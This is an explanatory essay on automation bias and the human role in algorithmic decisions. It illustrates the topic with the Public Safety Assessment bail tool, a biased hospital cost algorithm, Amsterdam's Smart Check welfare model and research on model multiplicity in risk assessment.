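# Automation bias and the human role in algorithmic decisions

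## Where people enter an algorithmic decision

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available information should lead to a different decision. Psychologists named it in the 1990s after watching airline pilots trust faulty cockpit computers. The same worry now applies to courts, benefits offices, child protection agencies and hospitals, where staff read a computer-generated score about a person before deciding what happens to them. The usual safeguard is to have a human make the final decision. How well this works depends on that human and on the people who decided, years earlier, what the computer would predict, which records it would use, and what score would count as high.

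All of these people play a part in US bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a newly arrested person may go home until the case ends, and on what conditions. One common tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), gives the judge an estimate of how likely the person is to miss court or be arrested again, and is simple enough to work through on paper. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, created it in 2013, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the initiative that helps courts use it.

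### From nine facts to three scores

*Montana Pretrial Public Safety Assessment*, from the Montana Court Administrator's Office, is a sample report on a fictional defendant, a 41-year-old arrested on 8 April 2026 for trespass and a first theft. The defendant scores 2 out of 6 for failure to appear and 3 out of 6 for new criminal activity, with no flag for violence. The published scoring rules for the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) produce these results if the defendant has one old misdemeanor conviction and served a month in jail for it.

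Researchers were the first people to shape the case, more than a decade before the arrest, when they assembled *training data*, the past records from which a model learns. According to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, they started with 1,515,051 cases from seven states, the District of Columbia and the federal courts, then kept only the 746,525 in which the defendant had left jail before the case ended. Defendants who stay in jail cannot skip a hearing, so their records don't show whether they would have attended if released.

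The researchers also had to pick the *label*, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, which is often a stand-in for what its users care about. A judge wants to know whether the defendant will commit a crime, but no court has complete records of that, so the researchers used arrests. The *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) called this outcome "new criminal activity" but defined it as an arrest. By 2020 the official name had changed to "new criminal arrest", which is more accurate, though Montana's form keeps the old one. Failure to appear is a stand-in too. A missed hearing counts only if the court responded with an arrest warrant or something similar, so a defendant with a lenient judge can miss a hearing and still be recorded as a success.

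A *feature* is a piece of information about a case that the model uses as input. The researchers kept the nine most predictive of the 960 candidates in the datasets. All but age concern the current charge or the defendant's criminal history, and race and gender are not included. The *model* is the rule that turns features into a *score*, the numerical output for a case before anyone decides what to do about it. Here the rule is a points table. According to *Man and Machine*, a review of risk tools in the courts (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), the researchers apparently estimated the weights by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easy.

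The sample defendant's scores below use the points from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). A dash means the score does not use that feature.

| Feature | This defendant | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 41 | – | 0 | – |
| Current violent offence | No | – | – | 0 |
| Pending charge at arrest | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
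| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior violent conviction | None | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed hearing, past two years | None | 0 | 0 | – |
| Missed hearing, older | None | 0 | – | – |
| Past sentence of 14 days or more | Yes | – | 2 | – |
| Total points | | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Result | | 2 out of 6 | 3 out of 6 | No flag (a flag needs 4 points) |

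People chose each of these numbers, including the age cutoff. A 22-year-old with the same record would get two extra points for being under 23, which would raise the new-arrest score to 4.

Local staff then complete the assessment. In Boone County, Missouri, court services staff do this before the hearing, according to Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)*. They may not alter the features or the points, and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) strictly prohibits calculating scores by hand, to avoid human error.

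That still leaves staff a fair amount of judgement. The initiative's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) requires them to use only official records and ignore anything the defendant says in an interview. If they cannot find out whether an out-of-state charge is still open, they leave it out. Some answers depend on local legal custom. For example, a 30-year-old's only record might be a guilty plea to a misdemeanor, still awaiting sentence at the time of a new arrest. If the county treats the plea as the end of the case, it counts as a conviction, which adds one point and gives a new-arrest score of 2. If the county waits for the sentence, the plea counts as a pending charge, which adds three points and gives a score of 3.

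### The recommendation and the judge

A *recommendation* is the action a system proposes after someone applies a rule to the score. The PSA has no such rule built in. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, a local team, usually including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and pretrial staff, draws up a grid that matches pairs of scores to levels of release. With scores of 2 and 3, the sample defendant would be released without supervision in Boone County and placed in the second of five risk levels under the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*. A *cutoff* is the score at which a case moves into another category or receives another recommendation. The sample defendant is just below one in Boone County, where a 4 for new arrest would have brought check-ins at least twice a month.

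The judge is the *reviewer*, the person who sees the output and makes or approves the decision. A judge who orders weekly check-ins for the sample defendant has made an *override*, a decision that departs from the recommendation. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge overrode the PSA-based recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where the judge had received it (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*).

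The argument for having a reviewer is that judges know things the points table leaves out, such as what a victim reports or whether the defendant has a job and a home. Even when charged with murder, a 30-year-old with a clean record gets the lowest possible score on both scales, and only two points for violence, which is too few for the flag. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a defendant's demeanour and the judge's own fatigue can also influence the judge's prediction, and neither affects the points table.

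Both the tool and the judge can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* treats someone as risky who would have done fine, such as a defendant given cash bail who would have come to every hearing and stayed out of trouble. A *false negative* treats someone as safe who was not, as when the sample defendant is released without supervision and never comes back to court. Even a tool that works exactly as advertised leads to many of both. In Boone County's grid, people with the sample defendant's new-arrest score have an 87% chance of staying arrest-free. Police will therefore arrest about 13 in every 100 of them, and a judge can't tell from the score which 13. At the top score of 6 the chance is still 70%, so a judge who jailed everyone with a 6 would mostly be jailing people who would have stayed arrest-free. False negatives are also easier to detect, because the court records a missed hearing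 but can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have come if released.

### Following the machine, and refusing to

Suppose the staff member who fills in the form records that the sample defendant missed a hearing last year. The defendant was in another county's jail that day, and the scoring rules do not count such an absence. The mistake adds two points, which raises the failure-to-appear score from 2 to 4 and, in Boone County, changes the recommendation from unsupervised release to twice-monthly check-ins. A judge who approves the check-ins even though the jail record is in the file makes a *commission error*, which means acting on a wrong automated output.

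A person makes an *omission error* when they miss a problem because the automated system did not flag it. Threats do not count as violent offences under the PSA's definitions, so a defendant may have threatened a witness and still have a "No" in the box for violence. A judge who takes the "No" to mean that the defendant poses no danger, and never considers a no-contact order, has made an omission error.

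Both terms come from aviation. In *Automation Bias*, a study of pilots in computerised cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined the bias as the omission and commission errors that result when people use automated cues as a shortcut instead of vigilantly seeking information. In an earlier simulator test, run by Mosier's group in 1992 and described in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them did. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. NASA supported further work, and Skitka's final report to the agency, *Automation*, found both kinds of error among students who knew that their automated aid was fallible and their gauges were not.

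The reason people do this is less settled. One explanation is that they rely on the output to save themselves the work of looking at the evidence. Another is that they look, but trust the machine over what they see. Jovchevski and colleagues use this difference to distinguish two types of automation bias. In *weak* automation bias, the person follows the output without consulting contrary evidence that is readily at hand. In *strong* automation bias, the person knows of the evidence and follows the output anyway. The judge who never opens the jail record shows the weak kind. The bias is strong if the judge reads the record, sees that the defendant could not have attended, and still orders the check-ins because the score is a 4. Making a judge read the file may therefore correct weak bias, but it does nothing for strong bias.

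Some readers will doubt that the strong kind exists. Jovchevski and colleagues rely partly on an experiment by Rosbach's team, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI help. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own view for the AI's. Switching made 29 of these estimates better and 38 worse. The 38, about 7% of the total, count as automation bias. A sceptic can reply that an expert who feels unsure and defers to a good system is behaving sensibly. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system can do, however unsure the user feels. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular earnings is probably creditworthy, knows that the scoring system was trained on too few such people, and still accepts its high-risk label.

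The loan officer is a convincing example because the officer has a specific reason to distrust the output in this case. The example of the pathologists is weaker because it counts only the switches that turned out badly, and the pathologists could not know at the time which ones those would be.

The same test separates automation bias from reasonable trust. It is sensible to follow a tool that is usually right when nothing in the case contradicts it, and a judge who does so and is wrong is unlucky rather than biased. Jovchevski and colleagues add that the contrary evidence must be within practical reach. A judge is not biased for missing a contradiction in a file that nobody could have read in the time allowed, though this may indicate a problem with the court. Deference also does not always come from trust. They cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers did not consider risk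 tools particularly reliable but still preferred to use them because this lowered their own professional risk.

Complacency is closely related to automation bias. In research on automation, it means that people detect fewer malfunctions when a machine runs a task than when they run it by hand. A judge who stops comparing reports with the record after seeing two hundred accurate ones has grown complacent, whether or not the next report is wrong. If it is wrong, and the jail record was available, the result is weak automation bias. The two overlap so much that Jovchevski and colleagues describe weak automation bias as resembling complacency.

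People can also trust an algorithm too little. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than the alternative, and it often follows seeing the algorithm make a mistake. A judge who releases a low-scoring defendant, learns that the defendant was arrested again, and ignores low scores from then on may be showing it. From the outside, this looks the same as the vigilance courts hope for, because a vigilant judge also overrides the tool. Only outcomes across many cases can show whether a judge's overrides improve on the tool.

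### The older problem of the control room

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), before anyone had named automation bias. She wrote about industrial plants, where designers saw human operators as unreliable and tried to design them out. She noted that designers' own errors can also be a major source of trouble. Designers also left operators whatever tasks they could not automate, often an arbitrary collection. Operators lost their skills through lack of practice, but needed them most when something unusual went wrong. Watching for rare faults was also hard, because even a motivated person cannot keep up visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

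Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a plant installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then gives the operator the "impossible task" of making sure that it is working. The operator cannot retrace the computer's decisions in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable.

A judge with a PSA report is better placed in one respect, because the report lists the nine answers and anyone can compare them with the record. But the judge cannot tell from the bench whether a past jail term deserves two points, or whether arrest was the right thing to predict. If those choices were mistakes, they affect every score. Two questions therefore apply to any such system: how far do the choices of the people who build it and set it up shape its results, and do reviewers correct the wrong results, accept them or add errors of their own?

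## Choosing the outcome, the training data and the features

The people who build an algorithm first decide what it should predict, then which past records to train it on and which facts about a person to give it. A choice that seems sensible to everyone involved can still go wrong, as American hospitals found.

### The outcome

Many US hospitals run programmes that provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments to patients with complex health needs. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to score patients and pick out those likely to need the most care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using the scores and health records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put forward anyone in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors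 to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

The manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient would cost over the year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients, as well as more severe diabetes and higher blood pressure.

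Medical spending depends on the care people get as well as the care they need. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that poorer patients may still struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work, and that doctors may treat Black patients differently. Leaving race out of the algorithm's features made no difference, because an accurate prediction of spending will understate the needs of anyone the health system spends too little on.

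The researchers simulated a selection without this gap to estimate how many places Black patients had lost because of it. They swapped healthier white patients above the cutoff for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real tool could be expected to match that, because the swaps used health records from the year the algorithm was predicting.

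In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models on the same hospital's patients, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each label.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
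| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top-scoring group, but the group accounted for less of the hospital's spending. Whether that is a drawback depends on the programme's purpose.

Cost was a defensible choice. The programme exists partly to save money, insurers keep good records of spending, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost to measure the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind. But these programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on other care, such as primary care. Even a hospital that cared only about its budget might therefore do better to predict avoidable costs.

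The doctors who reviewed the scores did little to correct the bias against Black patients, even though they had information from each patient's records. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance, while picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors because it leaves out practical obstacles to enrolment that the researchers could not observe.

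Changing the label worked better. When Obermeyer's team contacted the manufacturer, its staff repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined health with cost, and left the rest of the system unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Finding the problem required a second measure of what the hospital cared about, because the obvious test, checking the algorithm's predictions against actual costs, could not have revealed it.

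Choosing an outcome is harder for courts, because they can't measure offending directly. Their tools usually predict a missed court date, a new arrest or a new arrest for violence, according to *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023). An offence leads to an arrest only if someone reports it or the police discover it, and an officer then chooses an arrest over a fine or a warning. It leads to a conviction only if a prosecutor also brings charges and a court finds the person guilty.

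Arrests are plentiful and appear in the records quickly, which makes them convenient to predict, but they also depend on where the police look. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites survey data in which Black Americans make up about 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests. A tool that predicts any arrest, as the PSA's main arrest score does, will treat some of that difference in policing as a difference in behaviour.

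Many researchers prefer to predict arrests for violence, since victims often report violent crimes and police have less discretion over them. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. For robbery and assault, police generally arrested white offenders at higher rates than Black offenders. For murder and rape, the rates were similar after the researchers adjusted for state. Much of the gap arose because police made fewer arrests in places with a larger share of Black offenders. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that people in these places may be less willing to cooperate.

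If that pattern holds, a violent-arrest label could understate the risk that some Black defendants pose, the reverse of what happens with drugs. The evidence covers only crimes known to the police that involved a single offender and a single victim. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that arrests for violence are racially biased too, but Fogliato and colleagues note that the racial mix of violent offenders in victims' reports roughly matches the mix in arrest records. The case that arrest records overstate Black offending is therefore strong for drugs but much weaker for violence.

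Builders could predict convictions instead of arrests, as the builders of Britain's Offender Group Reconviction Scale did. This excludes arrests that did not lead to a conviction. But court cases take time, guilty people drop out of the data when their cases collapse, and each extra stage adds another official's discretion. A poorer defendant who would have to wait in jail for a trial may also plead guilty to a charge that a wealthier defendant would fight.

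One advantage of using missed court dates as the outcome is that courts observe them directly, wherever the police patrol. But judges differ in when they issue warrants, and a missed hearing shows little about whether someone is dangerous. It may not even show unwillingness to attend, since unreliable transport can make someone late for court. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, gives a similar example of an employer who defines a good worker as one who is rarely late. If poorer people live further from the office and depend on unreliable transport, this definition counts against them however well they work.

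### The training data

Arrest records partly reflect how heavily police patrol an area. Suppose Northside and Southside each have 1,000 residents with a criminal record, 200 of whom commit a new offence within a year. Police patrol Northside heavily and arrest half of its reoffenders, but they arrest only a quarter of those in Southside.

| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
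| People who offend | 200 | 200 |
| Chance that an offender is arrested | 50% | 25% |
| Arrests in the records | 100 | 50 |
| Risk that a model learns from the records | 10% | 5% |

The model scores Northside residents as twice as risky, although they offend at the same rate. If policing stays the same, next year's records will show 100 and 50 arrests again, and the predictions will look perfect.

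Removing the neighbourhood from the model would not solve this if the model also counts past arrests. Someone who has offended four times will have about two arrests if they live in Northside but only one if they live in Southside, so the Northside resident will get a higher score for the same behaviour. Zuiderveen Borgesius adds that predictions can make the bias worse. If commanders send more patrols to wherever the model predicts crime, Northside's arrests will rise further, and the next model will be trained on those arrests.

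The solution is to estimate how many offences each arrest represents. The number of offences equals arrests divided by the arrest rate, so Northside has 100 / 0.5 = 200 offences and Southside has 50 / 0.25 = 200. Police records contain only the arrests, so Zilka and colleagues used two national surveys to get the arrest rates, one asking people about their own drug use and drink-driving and the other asking about crimes they have suffered. They then applied four risk scores, including the PSA's two arrest scores, to people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas.

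When the researchers compared Black and white people of similar age and the same sex with similar arrest records, Black people's scores were higher by 0.5 to 2.8% of each scale's range. When they compared people with similar *estimated offending*, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11%. The larger figures depend on some strong assumptions. National arrest rates may not fit Harris County, and the researchers had to assign the unrecorded offences to individuals by simulation. But the comparison shows how a tool can seem almost unbiased to someone who checks it only against arrest records.

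Some people are missing from the records. The PSA's builders had to leave out defendants who stayed in jail, an instance of the selective labels problem. Other people are recorded with the wrong outcome. Fogliato and colleagues warn that tools may severely underestimate the risk of reoffending among sex offenders, because many of their crimes never lead to an arrest. In the hospital data, sick people who could not get to a doctor appeared to have low costs.

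In other cases the records consist of past decisions by the officials the tool is meant to help. The child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, which is not the same as whether someone will harm the child. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications and trained it on its own earlier admissions decisions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the staff had done so.

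A model can also exaggerate the pattern it learns. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe a study by Khern-am-nuai and Leying Zou of US mortgage applications from 2019, in which a standard model trained on lenders' decisions widened the racial gap in approvals by over 13%. When the researchers required the model to approve different groups at more similar rates, approvals rose from 4,722 to 12,494 for Black applicants and by about 6% for everyone else. The model's accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points overall and by almost 15 points for Black applicants.

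Accuracy here means only agreement with the lenders' decisions, so a fairer model that scores lower is not necessarily worse at identifying creditworthy applicants. If the lenders wrongly turned down a creditworthy Black applicant, a model that approves the application is counted as making an error. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai make the same argument about criminal justice, where a model that is worse at predicting arrests need not be worse at predicting crime if arrests are a biased measure of it. They add that builders can often find an equally accurate model with smaller racial gaps, because models with the same accuracy can make different predictions (model multiplicity).

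The argument correctly establishes that a measured loss of accuracy may not be a real one, but not how much of the loss is real. Some of the extra mortgages would presumably have gone to people who could not repay them, and we can't tell how many from records of approvals and refusals.

### The features

Deleting the sensitive trait is the simplest response to discrimination, but it often fails because other features act as *proxies*, meaning they carry information about the trait. In a segregated city, a person's postcode is a good predictor of their ethnicity. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants in US data tend to be younger than white defendants, so age can be a proxy too. The PSA adds two points for being under 23, and Black defendants will therefore receive those points more often. But young people also get arrested more, so removing age would lose useful information.

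Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus describe the dilemma in a 2020 comment in *Nature*, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in their course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. If a parole tool drops ethnicity but keeps the number of previous offences, it keeps any racial bias in the policing that produced that number. Nearly every useful feature has a similar history, so builders who consistently exclude such features end up with no data at all.

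A builder can look for proxies by trying to predict the sensitive trait from the remaining features, or by comparing the model's errors across groups. Both checks require data on the trait, so an agency that refuses to record ethnicity or nationality cannot easily find out whether its tool discriminates on those grounds.

Leaving a trait out of a model can also hurt the people it describes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research by Skeem's team suggesting that tools which treat women like men may overpredict women's reoffending. Suppose the data include 800 men and 200 women with the same record, and 40% of the men and 20% of the women are arrested again. A model that ignores gender will learn from 320 + 40 = 360 arrests among 1,000 people and give everyone with that record a risk of 36%. This is nearly right for the men but almost double the true figure for the women. The PSA leaves out gender,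 so it could make this kind of error. The alternative is to give a man a worse score than a woman with an identical record, which many people would also call unfair.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the standard warning about using a sensitive trait. In 2013 the Dutch tax authority introduced a model that used nationality, among other inputs, to score applications for the risk of fraud or error. It disproportionately flagged parents without Dutch nationality as high-risk, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories*. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. The model was only part of the problem, since officials decided how to treat the people it flagged.

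Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) calls on governments to stop using nationality and ethnicity when they score people as potential suspects. The case for such a ban is stronger than the case for ignoring gender, because including gender would correct an error that harms women, whereas using nationality directed suspicion at people who were already at a disadvantage. But a ban on nationality alone would still allow proxies for it. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts that Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients partly by their clothing and their fluency in Dutch, and fluency can indicate where someone was born.

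### Amsterdam tries to do it properly

Officials in Amsterdam knew about these failures when they began designing Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, in 2019. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes a later investigation of the model by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. In the existing system, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or turn up at the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's first review, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find more real problems.

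The label was whether an application was "investigation-worthy", and the city took it from 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The label also did not mean fraud, since a paperwork mistake could make an application worth investigating. The training data came from people the city had already chosen to investigate. More than half of these cases had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7% of the city's welfare recipients.

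The builders were more careful with the features. They used 15, including the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. They left out gender and nationality, and avoided postcodes because these might reveal ethnicity. They also dropped age after the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected to it. The city also chose a type of model that lets staff see how each feature contributes to a score.

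For the first test, the city ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. Despite the choice of features, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30% more often than Dutch nationals. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one.

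These comparisons depend on how one defines fairness. The city measured wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in their group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants fared worse, at 17.7% against 13.7%. If one instead measures the share of flagged people who had done nothing wrong, Dutch applicants fared worse, at 39.6% against 33.3%. Lighthouse Reports points out that when the true rate of problems differs between groups, narrowing one of these gaps will widen another.

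The city's remedy was *reweighting*, which makes some past cases count for more than others in training. Suppose the records contain 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 were investigation-worthy, and 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 were. The builder can count each of the 60 as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western applicants as 1.25 cases, so that both sets add up to 50. Swapping the weights for the Western applicants also gives 50 and 50, so the weighted data contain no link between nationality and the label for the model to learn through proxies. The city still did not use nationality as a feature, but it had to know each applicant's nationality to calculate the weights.

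Reweighting assumes that the difference in the records comes from bias rather than a real difference between applicants. The city had some reason to suspect bias because its labels were subjective, but unlike Obermeyer's team, it had no independent measure to settle the question. On the test data, reweighting almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The gap between parents and other applicants grew, but the city had not checked for that.

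In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, one employee would check each flag, another would investigate and a third would make the final decision. Staff also had training and written instructions to guard against automation bias.

In the pilot, the model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was barely better at finding applications that deserved flagging. The bias had also changed direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, and women 22% more often than men.

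A model trained on data in which half the cases are problems will overestimate the rate of problems among ordinary applicants, which partly explains this. The city could have corrected for that by raising the cutoff. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Some of it may be chance, because a pilot of this size produces fairly few wrongly flagged people in each group. The new applicants may also have differed from the old ones in ways the weights did not fit.

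Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another year to work on the model, but he accepted that the city could not "definitely" say it was not discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. He later said he would have found such a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The project had cost the city an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from Deloitte.

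The best argument for continuing the pilot was that the caseworkers were biased too. The city had also tested them, which few agencies do before they bring in a model, and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others. Stopping the pilot returned the work to these caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that stopping was also a decision, in favour of a process with its own biases. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times. A model's errors are at least easier to measure and adjust, as the hospital algorithm's manufacturer showed.

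This defence would be stronger if Smart Check had done better than the caseworkers, but in the pilot it had much the same biases and sent more people to the investigators. The city also could not compare the two on the same applications because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening by then. The evidence on caseworkers does show that a city can't make its decisions fair just by giving up on algorithms.

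Other critics objected to the model's purpose, whatever its error rates. The Participation Council argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, would rather see governments address the causes of discrimination than optimise a model afterwards. She also suggests that it may be better to prevent fraud. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, asked why Amsterdam did not instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. If that model made a mistake, someone would get an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

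## Choosing between models, and letting an AI agent choose

After settling on an outcome, training data and features, a builder still has to choose a model. A builder who tries several methods often can't choose by accuracy alone, because several of the resulting models are about equally accurate but give different results for the same person. Researchers call this *model multiplicity* or the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which several witnesses give believable but incompatible accounts of one crime.

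Suppose a court wants to predict which of 100 released defendants the police will arrest again. A developer builds two models, and each predicts correctly for 80 of the defendants.

| Defendants | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 60 | Right | Right |
| 61 to 80 | Right | Wrong |
| 81 to 100 | Wrong | Right |

The models give opposite predictions for the 40 people numbered 61 to 100. If the court picks A, people 81 to 100 get a wrong prediction, and if it picks B, people 61 to 80 do. Both models are 80% accurate, so a builder who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer either.

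If two models each make yes-or-no predictions about the same 100 people and each is wrong about 20, they can disagree about at most 40 people. They disagree about a person only when one of them is wrong, so their disagreements cannot outnumber their combined errors. They would agree about everyone if they made the same 20 errors, and would disagree about 32 people on average if their errors were unrelated.

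### Measuring the disagreement

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposed two measures that a builder could report alongside a model's error rate. Both compare a baseline, the model the builder would normally use, with every competing model whose error rate is within a small tolerance of the baseline's. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that would change if the builder swapped the baseline for one competing model. *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model.

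Ambiguity can be much larger than discrepancy. Suppose the builder has five models instead of two, each wrong about a different 20 of the 100 defendants. Any two models disagree about 40 defendants, so discrepancy is 40%. But switching models could change the result for every defendant, so ambiguity is 100%.

Marx and colleagues calculated both measures on records of Florida defendants that the news organisation ProPublica had collected to investigate COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. One competing model was 1% less accurate than the best, yet it gave a different prediction for over 17% of the defendants. The predictions for 44% depended on which of the competing models was used. The researchers also proved that discrepancy can't exceed twice the baseline's error rate plus the tolerance, which is where the 40 in the example comes from. Less accurate tools can therefore produce more arbitrary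 results, and predictions of rearrest are not very accurate.

Many tools give a probability instead of a yes or no. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) extended the measures to these tools. It defines ambiguity as the share of people whose estimated risk could shift by more than a chosen amount. For predictions of rearrest, ambiguity was 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people, a difference that an overall figure would not show.

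These measures describe the worst case because they are based on the competing model that would change the most results. Models that a builder would seriously consider may agree much more. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to inform decisions about parole and prison conditions. They trained new models on 17,542 releases and found that similarly accurate ones agreed substantially more often than the theoretical minimum. They accepted only models in which a prisoner's progress in rehabilitation lowers the score, and excluding the less plausible models may have increased agreement. Multiplicity is therefore a reason to measure disagreement on the data at hand, but it doesn't show that every score is arbitrary.

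### Looking for the least discriminatory model

A builder who stops at the first accurate model may miss an equally accurate one that treats groups more evenly. Singh and Castillo cite work by Dai's team showing that a model picked at random from the accurate ones may discriminate significantly more than the least discriminatory of them. The argument for searching is that the builder doesn't have to give up accuracy. An agency can sometimes defend unequal error rates as necessary for accuracy, but not if another model is just as accurate without them.

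Singh and Castillo's computer search first finds the most accurate points table it can. Among tables that are nearly as accurate, it then looks for the one with the smallest gap between groups in false positive rates or false negative rates, whichever gap is larger. An outside audit had found that RisCanvi's false positive rates differed significantly between Spanish nationals and foreigners. The new models had smaller gaps and were more accurate than the tool in use, but the search doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the researchers also had 17 times as much training data.

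Someone who searches thousands of models for a narrow gap between groups will find one that looks fair partly by luck, especially when a group is small. Only 655 of the Catalan releases, for example, were of women. Amsterdam's reweighted welfare model also looked fair until the city tried it on new applicants. A builder can reduce this risk by checking the chosen model on later cases, as Singh and Castillo did with everyone released in 2019.

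The builder also has to decide which gap to close. In the Catalan data, 50% of prisoners under 30 reoffended, compared with 36% of older ones, so the builder faces the same trade-off between gaps as Amsterdam did. "Equally accurate" means equally good at predicting the label, which may itself be biased.

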